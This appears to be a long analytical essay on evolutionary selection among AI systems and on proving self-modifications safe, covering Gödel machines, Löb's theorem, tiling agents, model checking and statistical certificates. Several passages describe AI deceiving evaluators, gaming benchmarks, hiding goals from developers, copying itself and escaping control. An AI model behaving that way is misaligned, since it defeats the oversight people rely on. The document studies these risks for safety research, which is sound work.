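Knowing that average fitness will approach 10 also doesn't reveal which programs will achieve it. New programs replace the old ones in every generation of the tree, and two different trees can have the same limit.

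### High fitness and harm to people

A program's fitness affects people only through what the program does. Harris assumes that each program makes a separate contribution to human welfare, positive or negative, and defines μ(f) as the average contribution of programs with fitness f. If μ is continuous and has finite limits, and fitness converges to f*, expected welfare converges to μ(f*).

This is reassuring only if μ(f*) is good. If the fittest programs are those that addict their users, convergence makes the harm more certain. The formula also uses each program's share of the population, not the number of programs running. If one program in a million is dangerous, a billion running programs include a thousand dangerous ones.

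The result also fails if harm has no limit. In Harris's example, a program's contribution equals the logarithm of its fitness, so a program with zero fitness does infinite harm. Such programs may become rarer while expected welfare remains minus infinity. The same problem can arise with finite harms if they grow without limit. If the share of dangerous programs halves each generation but the harm each can do triples, expected harm rises by half each generation.

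Real harm is finite, since there are only about eight billion people to kill, but such a large maximum makes convergence much less useful. Suppose that each dangerous program would kill everyone, and that dangerous programs start as 10% of the population and their share shrinks by a tenth each generation. The expected loss, which is their share multiplied by eight billion deaths, stays above one life for about 195 generations. By then, the catastrophe would probably have happened.

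### Human judgment and automated scores

People may also give resources to programs that only seem useful. Harris models fitness as the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving the people who evaluate the programs. Suppose capability can contribute up to 6 and deception up to 4. Only a program at both maximums can reach the highest total of 10, so if fitness converges to 10, capability and deception must both converge to their maximums.

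Deception here means anything, intended or not, that raises an evaluator's opinion of a program without making the program more useful, such as a confident tone when it is wrong.

Harris assumes that capability and deception are independent and that programs inherit them separately. In practice, more of one might mean less of the other. If the most deceptive program could reach only 3 for capability, its total of 7 would exceed the 6 of an honest program with full capability, so selection would favour more deception and less capability. If it could reach only 1, its total would be 5 and selection would favour the honest program. The result therefore depends on how much evaluators can be fooled and how much capability a program has to give up to fool them.

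Harris provisionally suggests allocating resources by objective criteria, such as automated benchmarks, because fooling a human evaluator would then bring no reward. He concedes that programs could still exploit flaws in the benchmark. The same proof applies with "exploiting the test" in place of "deceiving the evaluator", so if exploits can contribute up to 4, selection drives their contribution to 4 as well.

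The benefit of automated scoring thus depends on which skill is worse to select for. A program that is good at manipulating people could use that skill wherever people supervise it, whereas a trick that works on one benchmark may be useless elsewhere. This argument for Harris's suggestion is reasonable, but it has two problems.

Even when an automated test does the selecting and no human judges the results, programs can still evolve to behave differently when tested, as Ofria's digital organisms did. An automated score can also leave out something people would notice. GenProg's empty list passed an automated check for sorting, but almost anyone who saw the output would have rejected it.

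People could use automated scores to choose parents and inspect the resulting programs separately. But if they delete every program that fails, passing the inspection becomes part of fitness, just as passing Ofria's test did.

### Would competition make AIs selfish?

The mathematics leaves open which traits will make AI systems fit in the real world. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that many of them will be harmful. He has two premises:

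1. Natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the effect of safety measures.
2. Evolution by natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour, and the conditions under which it produces cooperation are unlikely to hold for AI.

Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish, meaning that they pursue their own interests with little regard for people. He imagines companies that hand more and more decisions to AI agents because rivals who do so are cheaper and faster. Some companies tell their agents never to break the law, while others tell them only to avoid getting caught. The second kind of agent has more options, so its owners tend to do better and other companies copy it. Some developers may build altruistic agents, but Hendrycks expects less altruistic ones to outcompete them.

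Suppose half of all agents are lawful and half are unlawful, and the unlawful ones leave 5% more copies than the lawful ones in each round of competition. After 50 rounds, they make up 92% of the population. If fines and lost customers instead make them leave 5% fewer copies, their share falls to 7%. The first term of the Price equation has opposite signs in the two cases. Hendrycks's argument holds only if undesirable behaviour is correlated with commercial success, which depends on how often people detect the behaviour and how they respond.

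In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich reply that Hendrycks's argument uses "natural selection" in two senses. The first requires only the biologist Richard Lewontin's three minimal conditions: individuals vary, some leave more descendants than others, and the differences are heritable. Hendrycks argues that AI development will meet these conditions. But dog breeding meets them too, and many breeds are meek and obedient because breeders killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from reproducing. Boudry and Friederich attribute the tendency towards selfishness to the second sense, blind selection, in which no intelligent agent decides who reproduces.

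They call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes that control. By this standard AI is still domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop and release. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other language models in the wild and making slightly different copies of itself. People can be expected to reject systems that show signs of selfishness.

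AI also differs from typical biological evolution in how it passes on traits. Developers borrow ideas from rivals and make large changes at once, so lineages mix and selection has less influence over the result. Harris's tree leaves out this borrowing because each program on it has a single parent.

Boudry and Friederich stress that a domesticated AI can still be dangerous. An army could breed AI systems to be lethal, just as people have bred dogs to fight. They also count a situationally aware AI as selfish only if it has its own survival as an unconditional goal, whatever its designers want. An agent that hides its owner's crimes might have no interest in its own survival. Their reply weakens the case for expecting selfish AI, but an unselfish, domesticated AI can still harm people other than its breeder.

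### What the breeder can see

Breeders can select only on what they observe. An AI with some selfish goals might work out what its developers are looking for and hide those goals. Boudry and Friederich object that such an AI would already have to be selfish, so this can't explain how selection made it selfish. They add that a truly Darwinian account would need deception to increase gradually over many generations without the developers selecting against it, and that nobody has given a convincing reason to expect this.

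In Harris's model, such a gradual increase starts from a small accidental tendency to mislead evaluators rather than from a selfish program. The tendency grows if it attracts resources and successors can inherit and extend it. But the model's evaluators never change their criteria in response to what they see. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether developers notice deception and respond before it spreads. Developers who look for deception have an advantage over the model's evaluators, but the deception they fail to notice is the kind most likely to spread.

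Boudry and Friederich also point to dangerous technologies that became safer despite competition. Airlines compete partly on safety, and an airline that becomes less safe may lose customers. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed security failures, led to costly settlements and contributed to the company's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer as regulators raised standards.

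In these cases, accidents were visible and often expensive for the company responsible. An AI system that slightly worsens millions of people's decisions may never cause anything as noticeable as a plane crash. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI has a far wider range of uses than earlier technologies and that its developers understand it less well. They reply that breeders managed for centuries without knowing about DNA, though sometimes with bad results, such as new potato varieties that turned out to be poisonous. Breeders who don't understand how a system works can still select deliberately, but they are more likely to make mistakes.

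### Breeders and ecosystems

The dispute moved to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in April 2026. In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish a breeder scenario, in which people set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises from an open environment and whatever spreads best becomes common. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, equates the first with domestication and the second with going feral, so the two sides largely agree on what the dangerous case would look like.

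More than 30 years ago, Tom Ray built Tierra, a small digital ecosystem in which self-copying programs competed for memory and processor time. It had no fitness score. According to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, parasites evolved that had lost part of their copying code and used their neighbours' code instead. Their hosts then evolved resistance, and other programs evolved to exploit the parasites. Cooperative programs also appeared, followed by cheats.

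Tierra supports the claim that blind selection can produce exploitation without anyone intending it. It is much weaker evidence about how AI systems on the internet would treat people, because Tierra had no people to exploit or cooperate with. Its programs also changed at random, whereas an AI could borrow code from elsewhere and reason about which changes would help it spread.

According to The Brighter Side of News, Müller and colleagues consider breeder scenarios less likely to end in catastrophe, but not safe. The traits that people want in an AI may overlap with those that would help a feral AI, which is rarely the case with livestock. Breeding a cow to give more milk does not make it better at escaping from the farm, but breeding an AI for greater intelligence may also make it better at escaping human control.

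Boudry replied in the same journal that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close we are to a dangerous Darwinian regime. In Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, the response has three main parts:

- Breeders of complex AI will have to judge it by its behaviour, and such tests can easily miss rare catastrophic failures.
- Deception gives AI systems leverage over people, which could help them gain the ability to copy themselves with heritable variation.
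- Other researchers have reported AI systems copying themselves without explicit instructions, and breaking into computers to do so.

The first point does not depend on AI going feral, and Boudry and Friederich's account of domestication does not answer it. The third point shows that a technical barrier has weakened, but copying alone is not evolution. Boudry and Friederich give the example of computer viruses, most of which spread without mutating and so cannot adapt. Müller and colleagues agree that the reported copying did not result from evolution, and argue only that it makes a transition to the ecosystem scenario possible.

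They also appeal to the precautionary principle and say that the only acceptable policy is to prepare for the worst outcomes experts consider possible. The Rio Declaration, which they quote, makes the weaker claim that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Cheap monitoring of self-copying AI systems would meet that standard even if the ecosystem scenario is unlikely. A costly ban would need more evidence that the scenario is likely or that the ban would prevent it.

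Many real cases fall between the two scenarios. Suppose a company releases a model whose weights anyone can download. Thousands of people modify it, combine it with other models and share the results, and the most popular versions become the starting point for further changes. People make choices at every step, but nobody controls the whole lineage. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators need measurable thresholds for when a deployment has become evolvable enough to require controls. Without them, two people could agree on all the facts about the downloaded model and still disagree about whether it has gone feral.

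### Selection on effects that nobody notices

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen have made a more sweeping argument, known as substrate-needs convergence. The substrate is the physical material that a system is made of. The argument concerns AI that can maintain and replace its own parts without human help, and it runs roughly as follows:

1. Such a system has many parts, which change over time and affect their surroundings in countless ways.
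2. Some of these effects happen to help the parts that cause them to persist or multiply, so those parts become more common.
3. Artificial parts need different conditions from human bodies. Computer hardware has no need for breathable air or edible plants, for example.
4. The surroundings therefore gradually change to suit the hardware and become deadly to people.
5. No control system can detect and correct every such effect, so the change cannot be stopped, even if the AI's original goals were good.

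The second step follows from the Price equation if the changes are heritable. The fifth step is the weakest. A control system can keep harmful variants rare without correcting every one, as long as it removes them faster than selection multiplies them. If a harmful part leaves 10% more copies than other parts in each generation, removing a little over 9% of those copies each time is enough to stop it spreading. And if copying is exact, the software may have very little heritable variation for selection to act on.

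Landry and Ellen could reply that some harmful effects will go unnoticed, so their rate of removal will be zero. This is possible, but it depends on how well detection works and doesn't follow from the impossibility of perfect control. An effect large enough to make the planet uninhabitable would also be hard to miss for ever, though people might notice it too late to reverse it.

Boudry and Friederich do not discuss this argument, but they give a reason to doubt it. They expect a highly intelligent AI that escaped human control to plan its own development, and see no reason why it would let blind evolution shape it instead. If they are right, the AI's goals would have more influence on the outcome than the needs of its hardware, which would help people only if those goals were good.

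### Would an AI choose to improve itself?

All these arguments assume that AI systems will go on producing more capable successors. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that many of them would have good reason not to. He starts from the standard argument that a more capable AI with different goals would threaten people, and argues that it would threaten the less capable AI that built it for the same reason. He says that talk of an AI's fears and wants can be a metaphor for how it behaves.

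Suppose a first AI makes paper clips and builds a more capable AI to help. It has several ways to give the second AI suitable goals, and Salib finds a problem with each:

- It could copy its own instructions. But if they reward each AI only for the clips that it makes itself, the two will compete for metal.
- It could connect both AIs to one shared score. But training may have given the first AI a slightly different goal from the score, such as bending metal. The second might learn to prefer casting, which makes more clips but defeats the first AI's goal.
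- It could make exact copies of itself. But if its goal is to bend as much metal as possible itself, every copy is a rival.

An AI could also run the same software on faster hardware. Salib considers this less risky for the AI, but the AI might have to build a chip factory, which people would probably notice.

Whether an AI holds back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: self-improvement, recognising its risk, and giving its successor the right goals. If it can recognise the risk before it gains the other two abilities, it waits. If it learns to give successors the right goals first, it has no reason to wait and can improve at full speed. Salib thinks recognising the risk is the easiest of the three and giving successors the right goals is the hardest, so he predicts that progress will stall for a time at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have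 their way".

AIs often don't get to decide whether to self-modify. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents rewrote their own code because the algorithm prompted them to, and the algorithm discarded any that could no longer edit code. Those agents may have lacked the self-regarding goals that Salib has in mind, but the example shows that whoever runs the process can make willingness to self-modify a condition of survival.

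Selection could also undermine AIs' reluctance to improve themselves. Suppose 99% of AIs refuse to do so, while the other 1% agree and pass on their willingness. If the willing ones gain 20% more resources per generation than the rest, they outnumber the others after about 25 generations. Salib anticipates this kind of arms race and replies that AIs may be better than people at cooperating to prevent one, citing work in algorithmic game theory. To prevent it, the reluctant AIs would have to detect and stop the willing ones, or the people allocating the resources would have to stop rewarding improvement.

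## Can a change be proved safe before it is made?

Salib's reluctant AI would risk less by creating a successor if it could first prove that the successor would serve its goals. People who run self-modifying systems also have reason to want proof, because an evolved program can pass a test without having the property the test was meant to detect. Rice's theorem rules out a program that judges every possible change correctly, but a system can still refuse any change it can't prove acceptable.

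### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a computer that runs two programs side by side. One deals with the environment, for example by controlling a robot, and can be any ordinary learning algorithm. The other searches for a proof that a rewrite of the machine's software would be useful. The rewrite can replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

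The machine's goal is a formula called its utility function. In the standard case this is the total reward that the machine can expect from now until its last time step T:

u = E[r(now) + … + r(T)]

To prove anything about u, the searcher needs axioms, which the designer writes in advance:

- Hardware: how each instruction changes the contents of memory.
- Rewards and costs: which inputs count as reward, and what each instruction and action costs.
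- Environment: what is known about how the surroundings respond to the machine, such as a set of probability distributions that includes the true one.
- Mathematics: arithmetic, probability theory and rules for handling strings of symbols.
- Initial state: the software that the machine starts with, including the proof searcher itself.
- Utility: the formula for u.

For instance, one reward axiom might be that the total rises by 3 whenever a certain two-bit input is 11.

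The searcher tries short programs that write proofs. These programs can lengthen a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording what is in memory at a given moment, so every step is valid. Each program gets running time in proportion to a probability that falls with its length. With ten possible instructions, a program of twenty instructions has a probability of 10⁻²⁰, so the search may take about 10²⁰ times as long as that program would take alone. At a billion steps a second, that is about 3,000 years for every step the program needs. Schmidhuber calls the search optimal in its order of complexity because this factor does not depend on how hard the problem is. The machine can also replace the searcher with a faster one if it finds a proof that doing so would help.

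### The exact condition for a rewrite

Before the machine adopts a rewrite, it must prove this inequality for some time t₁:

u(switch to the rewrite at t₁) > u(do not switch at t₁)

The right-hand side includes the value of continuing to search. Suppose a rewrite would bring an expected total reward of 110, while the old software would bring 100 if it never changed. If the old software would bring an expected 115 by searching a little longer and adopting something better, the inequality is false and the machine keeps searching.

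Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows almost immediately. If the axioms are consistent and the machine has proved the inequality, switching now has higher utility than waiting for any alternative the searcher might produce later. This optimality is relative to the axioms, the machine's resources and its current searcher. The theorem doesn't show that the rewrite is the best possible program, or that the machine will ever find a rewrite it can justify.

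The condition gives some protection against bad changes. The machine can replace its utility function only if the new one is better according to the old one, so it can't adopt a bogus function with enormous rewards. But the condition includes no test for harm, so a designer who wants a safe machine has to put safety into the utility function. Schmidhuber notes that if repeatedly triggering a pleasure centre maximises reward, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and do only that.

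### Why the proofs are rarely available

Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Schmidhuber accepts that his Gödel machine must therefore ignore some useful rewrites, as well as those whose benefit it can't prove with the time and memory it has. He argues that humans can't do much either when a rewrite's benefit has no proof. But people often improve programs by trying changes out, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

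A few benefits are easy to prove. Suppose an agent's file search takes ten seconds, and a new version takes five and provably returns the same results for every input. Proving that the new version is better doesn't require calculating the agent's total future reward, as long as time has value and switching uses few resources. Schmidhuber makes the same point about doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher.

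Suppose the change is one new sentence in the prompt of a language-model agent. The hardware axioms would be long but obtainable, and the initial state would include the model's billions of weights. The proof would have to trace the sentence's effect through all those weights to the answers the model might give. It would also need axioms about what users do with those answers, and nobody has a reliable set. A better theorem prover would find proofs faster but would not supply the missing axioms.

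### Löb's theorem

A rewritten Gödel machine may rewrite itself again, relying on proofs that the original machine did not check. Schmidhuber answers that the original makes the first change only if it can prove that the change is good for all the later changes it affects. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 shows why the machine may be unable to prove this.

Let T be a consistent formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. By Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T proves φ. T therefore cannot show that its own proofs are reliable by proving this conditional for every statement φ.

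The theorem follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose T proves "if □φ, then φ".
2. Add "φ is false" to T as an axiom. The enlarged system then proves that □φ is false, in other words that T does not prove φ.
3. If T does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" cannot cause a contradiction. The enlarged system can follow this reasoning too, so it proves its own consistency.
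4. By Gödel's theorem, the enlarged system must be inconsistent.
5. So "φ is false" contradicts T, which means that T proves φ.

### Why an agent cannot simply trust its successor

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, applied Löb's theorem to agents that build other agents. They call an agent "tiling" if it approves the construction of very similar agents with similar goals, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. The most straightforward version of an agent that acts only on proofs fails to tile.

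Suppose agent A takes an action only if it has proved in T that the action is safe. A wants to build B, which follows the same rule and uses the same T but finds proofs faster. A can't list B's future actions, so it tries to reason about all of them at once:

1. B takes an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. So every action that B takes is safe.

A knows the first line from B's design. But for the second line, A must prove, for each action B might take, "if T proves this action is safe, then it is safe". By Löb's theorem, A can prove that in T only for actions that T already proves safe.

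This gap applies even to obviously terrible actions. Suppose B could open a dam above a town, and T proves that doing so is unsafe. To show from B's rule that B will leave the dam closed, A must show that T contains no proof that opening it is safe. Since T proves the opposite, such a proof would make T inconsistent. Showing that no such proof exists would therefore amount to proving T consistent, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

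Requiring proofs means that A must reject some safe changes because it can't prove they are safe. More seriously, this can happen even when B follows exactly the same rule as A. A acts on its own proofs, yet it can't establish that B's proofs will be equally reliable before it has seen them. The same problem arises when A reasons about what it will do itself tomorrow. Limiting the length of proofs doesn't remove the problem, since a version of Löb's theorem also holds for programs with limited memory and speed.

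### Partial solutions and their costs

A cannot solve the problem by adopting the axiom "whatever this system proves is true", where "this system" includes the new axiom. By Löb's theorem, the resulting system would prove every statement, including the false ones.

Alternatively, B could search for proofs, and A could check each one line by line before letting B act. Checking a proof is usually much quicker than finding it, and A would never have to trust B. But A's checker would have to approve every action B ever took, including those needed within a millisecond, and A could never hand the checking to a better program without facing the original problem again.

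Another solution gives each successor a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉₉. After a hundred steps the agent uses T₀, and the chain stops. Each successor may be faster than its parent, but its system can prove fewer statements.

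A method called parametric polymorphism avoids a fixed end by replacing the number of remaining levels with an unspecified whole number κ. In one simple version, an agent may act only after proving that the action leads to no harm in the next κ steps. All agents use the same proof system, which includes a limited rule for trusting its own proofs. If κ is greater than zero, whatever the system proves about κ is true of κ − 1.

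Suppose A has checked that building B does no harm in the first step. If B then acts, it must have a proof that no harm will follow for κ steps. The limited rule lets A conclude from this that κ − 1 steps will be harmless. With the first step, that makes κ harmless steps, so A can approve B. If κ is zero, there are no steps to check. B can approve its own successor by the same argument.

In a discussion of *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one participant points out that such an agent never discovers anything about the value of κ, so the chain need not run out. The drawback is that each agent accepts a slightly weaker version of what its successor proves. This simple version of the method suits goals that can be checked one step at a time, such as "never flood the town". It is harder to apply to an agent that seeks the best possible result.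 According to the same participant, the agents known to tile were those that accept any good enough action and those that improve on a fallback plan, while finding the optimal strategy was untenable.

### Successors smarter than their designers

An agent that builds a smarter successor has to approve it without knowing what it will do, a condition Arbital calls Vingean uncertainty. Researchers call this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection. Proof-based agents are a simple model of it, and later work has tried to replace their proofs with probabilities. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page lists several attempts, including "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard". A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it computes.

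Probabilities help because Löb's theorem applies only when an agent proves outright that φ is true if φ is provable. An agent that is 99% confident in its successor's conclusions has not proved this. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit this observation to Stuart Armstrong, who did not show that any such agent tiles. They sketch results for agents that maximise expected utility under several versions of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its evidence.

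Suppose an agent can either fix tomorrow's decision today or leave it to a successor that will know more. The agent values fixing it today at 8. If the successor will choose whatever is best by the agent's own standard, the agent may value leaving the decision open at 10, even without knowing which option the successor will choose.

*Understanding Trust* assumes, in effect, that the agent makes no error about its successor's choice. *Tiling Without Omniscience*, a working note that builds on it, allows an error of up to ε and derives that the final result is off by at most ε. In the example, an error of 0.5 would leave at least 9.5, still better than 8. But if each of a hundred successors added an error of 0.5, the total could reach 50. The note also cautions that its result doesn't guarantee that an agent can tile at all.

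To apply any of this to a language-model agent, someone would have to show that the agent follows the theorem's decision rule. The weights determine what the model computes, but having them doesn't provide a proof that it maximises anything or acts only when it has a valid argument. Even complete success would preserve only the agent's own standard, so if that standard leaves people out, every successor will disregard them too.

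### Edits that preserve a proved property

A more modest approach is to prove a few specific properties of a system and allow only changes that keep them. Diana Gordon of the US Naval Research Laboratory developed this approach for evolving agents in *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000). Each agent's plan is a finite-state machine, which has a fixed set of states and rules for moving between them. An evolutionary algorithm produces the first plan, and a model checker searches every reachable state for violations of the required properties. Once in service, the agent keeps evolving one mutation at a time, and its plan is checked again after each mutation unless a proof makes the check unnecessary.

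Gordon studies invariance properties, which hold if something never happens, and response properties, which hold if, whenever one thing happens, another eventually follows.

For example, suppose a coding agent starts in the state Editing and has this plan:

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | write | Editing |
| Editing | submit | Testing |
| Testing | test | Editing |
| Maintenance | erase | Maintenance |

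The designer wants the agent never to erase anything and wants every submission to be followed by a test. Both properties hold, because no route leads to Maintenance and the only thing the agent can do in Testing is test. Three possible edits have different effects:

| Edit | Never erase | Test after every submission |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "submit" | Holds | Holds |
| Go back to Editing after "submit" | Holds | Fails |
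| Go to Maintenance after "submit" | Fails | Fails |

Removing "submit" is safe because it makes no new sequence of actions possible. Gordon proves that removing a transition, or narrowing the conditions under which it occurs, preserves every property expressible in temporal logic, a standard language for statements about sequences of events.

Sending the agent back to Editing after "submit" can't lead to an erasure, because the agent could already reach Editing. But the agent can now submit its work and keep writing forever without testing it. In general, redirecting an action to a state that was already reachable preserves invariance properties but not necessarily response properties. Sending the agent to Maintenance lets it reach a state it couldn't reach before, so neither property is guaranteed, and here both fail.

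The guarantee for removals can hold even when an edit leaves the agent stuck. If an edit removed "test", the agent would be stuck after submitting, but the response property would still formally hold because the mathematics covers only action sequences that never end. Gordon avoids such cases by assuming that the learner always leaves the machine with a defined next step. A plan that allows no action sequences also satisfies every property, so the learner has to check that its plan is still useful.

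A system that only removed transitions would never gain an ability. Evolution needs additions, and those are the edits that need checking.

### When several agents change separately

Gordon's main example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. One rover collects samples and passes them to the second, which delivers them to the lander. The lander must never transmit to Earth while receiving a delivery.

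Suppose the lander evolves to stay in its transmitting state instead of switching to receiving. If the lander were alone, this change would be safe for any invariance property, because it makes no new state reachable. But the second rover still moves into its delivering state on the old schedule, and in that state it can only deliver. The lander can now transmit while the rover delivers, which the designer had forbidden.

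The redirection creates a new combination of states even though each state was already reachable on its own. Gordon shows that redirections therefore lose their guarantee when agents change separate plans, while removals keep theirs. Similarly, a team of language-model agents that each update their own instructions could still violate a property even if every update passes its own check.

### Rechecking only what changed

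Checking combinations takes a lot of computation. The rovers and lander have 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states and 12 joint actions, so their combined table has 144 entries. Ten agents with three states each would have 59,049 joint states. But if the lander changes its response to one joint action in one state, only four of the 144 entries can change, one for each combination of the two rovers' states. Gordon's incremental method revises those four entries, then searches for violations only from the affected states onwards.

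Some checks are even shorter. Suppose the coding agent gains an action, "comment", which takes it from Editing back to Editing. To confirm that the agent still never erases anything, we need only check that "comment" is not a forbidden action, because the change opens no new route. For response properties, Gordon's shortcut is sound, meaning that it never accepts a violation, but it rejects some harmless changes.

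Gordon timed the methods on randomly generated machines and found that one incremental method was up to half a billion times faster than checking from scratch, the largest gain reported. The gain depends on the edit and the property being checked. For the most general kind of edit, the worst-case search time is no better than when checking from scratch, because one new route can lead to every other state.

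### Neural networks and language-model agents

Deleting part of a finite-state plan only removes behaviour, but this guarantee does not carry over to neural networks, where deleting a connection can add behaviour. Suppose a tiny network opens a valve when 2x − 3y is greater than zero, where x is the pressure, between 0 and 1, and y is 1 if a worker is inside the tank and 0 otherwise. With a worker inside, 2x − 3y is at most −1, so the valve stays shut. If an edit deletes the connection from y, only 2x is left, and the valve opens at any pressure above zero, even with a worker inside.

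We can still work out which edits are safe in such a small network. If the weight on x changes from 2 to any positive number below 3, the score with a worker inside remains negative. Larger networks contain units that switch on or off depending on the input, and 300 such units can have as many as 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, on-off combinations. Verifiers can cover many combinations at once with cautious estimates, but these may be too loose to prove a true property. A round of training usually changes most of the weights, so an incremental check may have no unchanged part of the network to skip.

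Applying Gordon's method to the scaffolding around a language model is more practical. Gordon leaves open how an agent chooses among the actions its plan allows, and the proofs hold whatever it chooses. A language model could therefore make the choices while a finite-state machine determined which tools it could call next. The guarantee would hold only if the agent could not edit the machine or call tools by another route. If the agent could propose edits to the machine, a separate checker would have to approve them.

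The 2025 proposal by Melo and colleagues to assemble AI systems from proven parts also restricts the system in advance. Other researchers use statistical tests that limit the chance of accepting a bad change but do not prove that a change is safe.

For a language-model agent, the finite-state method proves things about the order of tool calls but little about their content. In the coding agent's plan, every use of "write" is the same action, whether the agent is fixing a spelling mistake or writing a virus. We could divide "write" into "write harmless code" and "write harmful code", but the machine would then need a way to tell them apart, which a proof about the machine doesn't provide.

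### From a proved property to an effect on people

Gordon takes the paper's title from Isaac Asimov's First Law, under which a robot may not harm a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. The law is too general to check, so designers have to replace it with specific properties, such as Gordon's example, "Never delete a user's file". An agent could be correctly proved to satisfy this property and still replace the contents of every file with blanks.

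A more careful designer could add a rule against overwriting files, but the agent might still email them to a stranger. Each new rule blocks only a kind of harm that someone has anticipated, and a search for unusual solutions may find one that nobody considered.

Even when a property is well chosen, its proof can also rest on a false description of the world. Consistent axioms do not prevent this in a Gödel machine. If its environment axioms imply that a bridge will hold ten tonnes when it will hold only five, the machine can validly prove that it should send a heavy lorry across. Schmidhuber adds that real hardware makes errors, so a realistic machine can at best prove statements that hold with some probability.

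We can sometimes allow for the possibility that a proof's assumptions are false by bounding the chance that they fail. If a proof rules out an event whenever its assumptions hold, and the chance that they ever fail is at most 1%, then the chance of the event is also at most 1%. This bound is only as reliable as the evidence for the 1% figure. Engineers can often measure failure rates for hardware, but it is much harder to justify such a figure for an assumption about how millions of users will respond to a new kind of program.

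Finally, the harm may occur outside the system that the proof describes. Gordon recounts that in 1991, when electricity demand in New York exceeded supply, the telephone company AT&T tried to help by putting its own generators on the local grid. This caused a local overload, and AT&T lost its own power. Its regional network failed, the failure spread across the country and to air traffic control, and air travel stopped nationwide. A proof that AT&T's generators would start correctly and supply the promised power could still have been valid. To rule out the nationwide stop in air travel, the designers would have had to model the power grid, the telephone network and air traffic control together, and they would have needed a reason to do so.

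## Can statistical tests limit the total risk of many changes?

Most changes to a language-model agent can't be proven good, but developers can test each one on a sample of tasks and keep it if it seems to help. Any such test has a false acceptance rate, the probability that it accepts a bad change. If that rate is 1% and the system proposes 500 bad changes, the test will accept five of them on average.

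Suppose a self-improving system tests 500 bad changes, and each has a 1% chance of passing. On average, five will pass. If the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. When each version builds on the last, every later version may inherit the mistake.

### Error budgets

An error budget limits this risk by fixing a total error probability, δ, and dividing it among all the tests. A developer who plans 500 tests and sets δ at 5% can run each one with a false acceptance rate of 0.01%.

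If nobody knows how many tests there will be, the rates can shrink as the tests go on. For example, test k can get a rate of δ/[k(k+1)], where δ is the total budget. If δ is 5%, the first test gets 2.5%, the second 0.83%, the tenth 0.045% and the 500th about 0.00002%. Since 1/[k(k+1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k+1), the first n rates add up to δ(1 − 1/(n+1)), which is always less than δ.

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. The chance of ever accepting a bad change is therefore at most 5%, however long the system runs and even if the tests are not independent. In a self-modifying system they usually aren't, because the result of one test affects which changes the system proposes next.

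### Statistical Gödel Machines

Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, build a procedure for self-improvement around such a budget. They first posted the paper in October 2025 and have since revised it heavily. Where the original Gödel machine needs a proof that a rewrite is useful, theirs needs a statistical certificate that the new version scores better than the current one:

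1. Any search method proposes changes and may screen them roughly.
2. The system picks one candidate and freezes it, along with the current version, the scoring rule and the test.
3. It reserves the next share of the error budget before seeing any results.
4. It compares the two versions on fresh tasks, and adopts the candidate only if the results meet the standard for a certificate.
5. It records the share as spent, even if the candidate fails or the test crashes.

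The procedure proposes and confirms changes in separate steps because a search that tries 100 candidates on the same ten tasks will probably find one that does well by luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to new tasks.

One kind of certificate works like a series of bets. The tester starts with $1 and, on each fresh task, bets 20% of the total that the candidate will beat the current version. A win multiplies the total by 1.2 and a loss multiplies it by 0.8. If the candidate is no better, the bets make no money on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches 1/α dollars is at most α. For the first test, α is 2.5% and the target is $40, which takes at least 21 wins. For the tenth, the target is $2,200, which takes at least 43. The tester can check the total as often as they like and stop once it reaches the target.

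Wu and colleagues prove that the chance of ever adopting a change that does not improve the score is at most δ. Changes that make no difference count as errors here. The proof allows the system to choose its candidates in any way, but it has several conditions:

- Each test must be valid given everything that has happened before it.
- The fresh tasks must come from the distribution that the score is meant to describe.
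- The score must stay the same throughout.
- The system must adopt exactly the version that it tested.
- No candidate may alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget.

A strict test also needs more evidence. For scores between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues show that a simple test will detect a true improvement of size μ with a probability of at least 1 − β if the number of tasks exceeds

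(2/μ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))².

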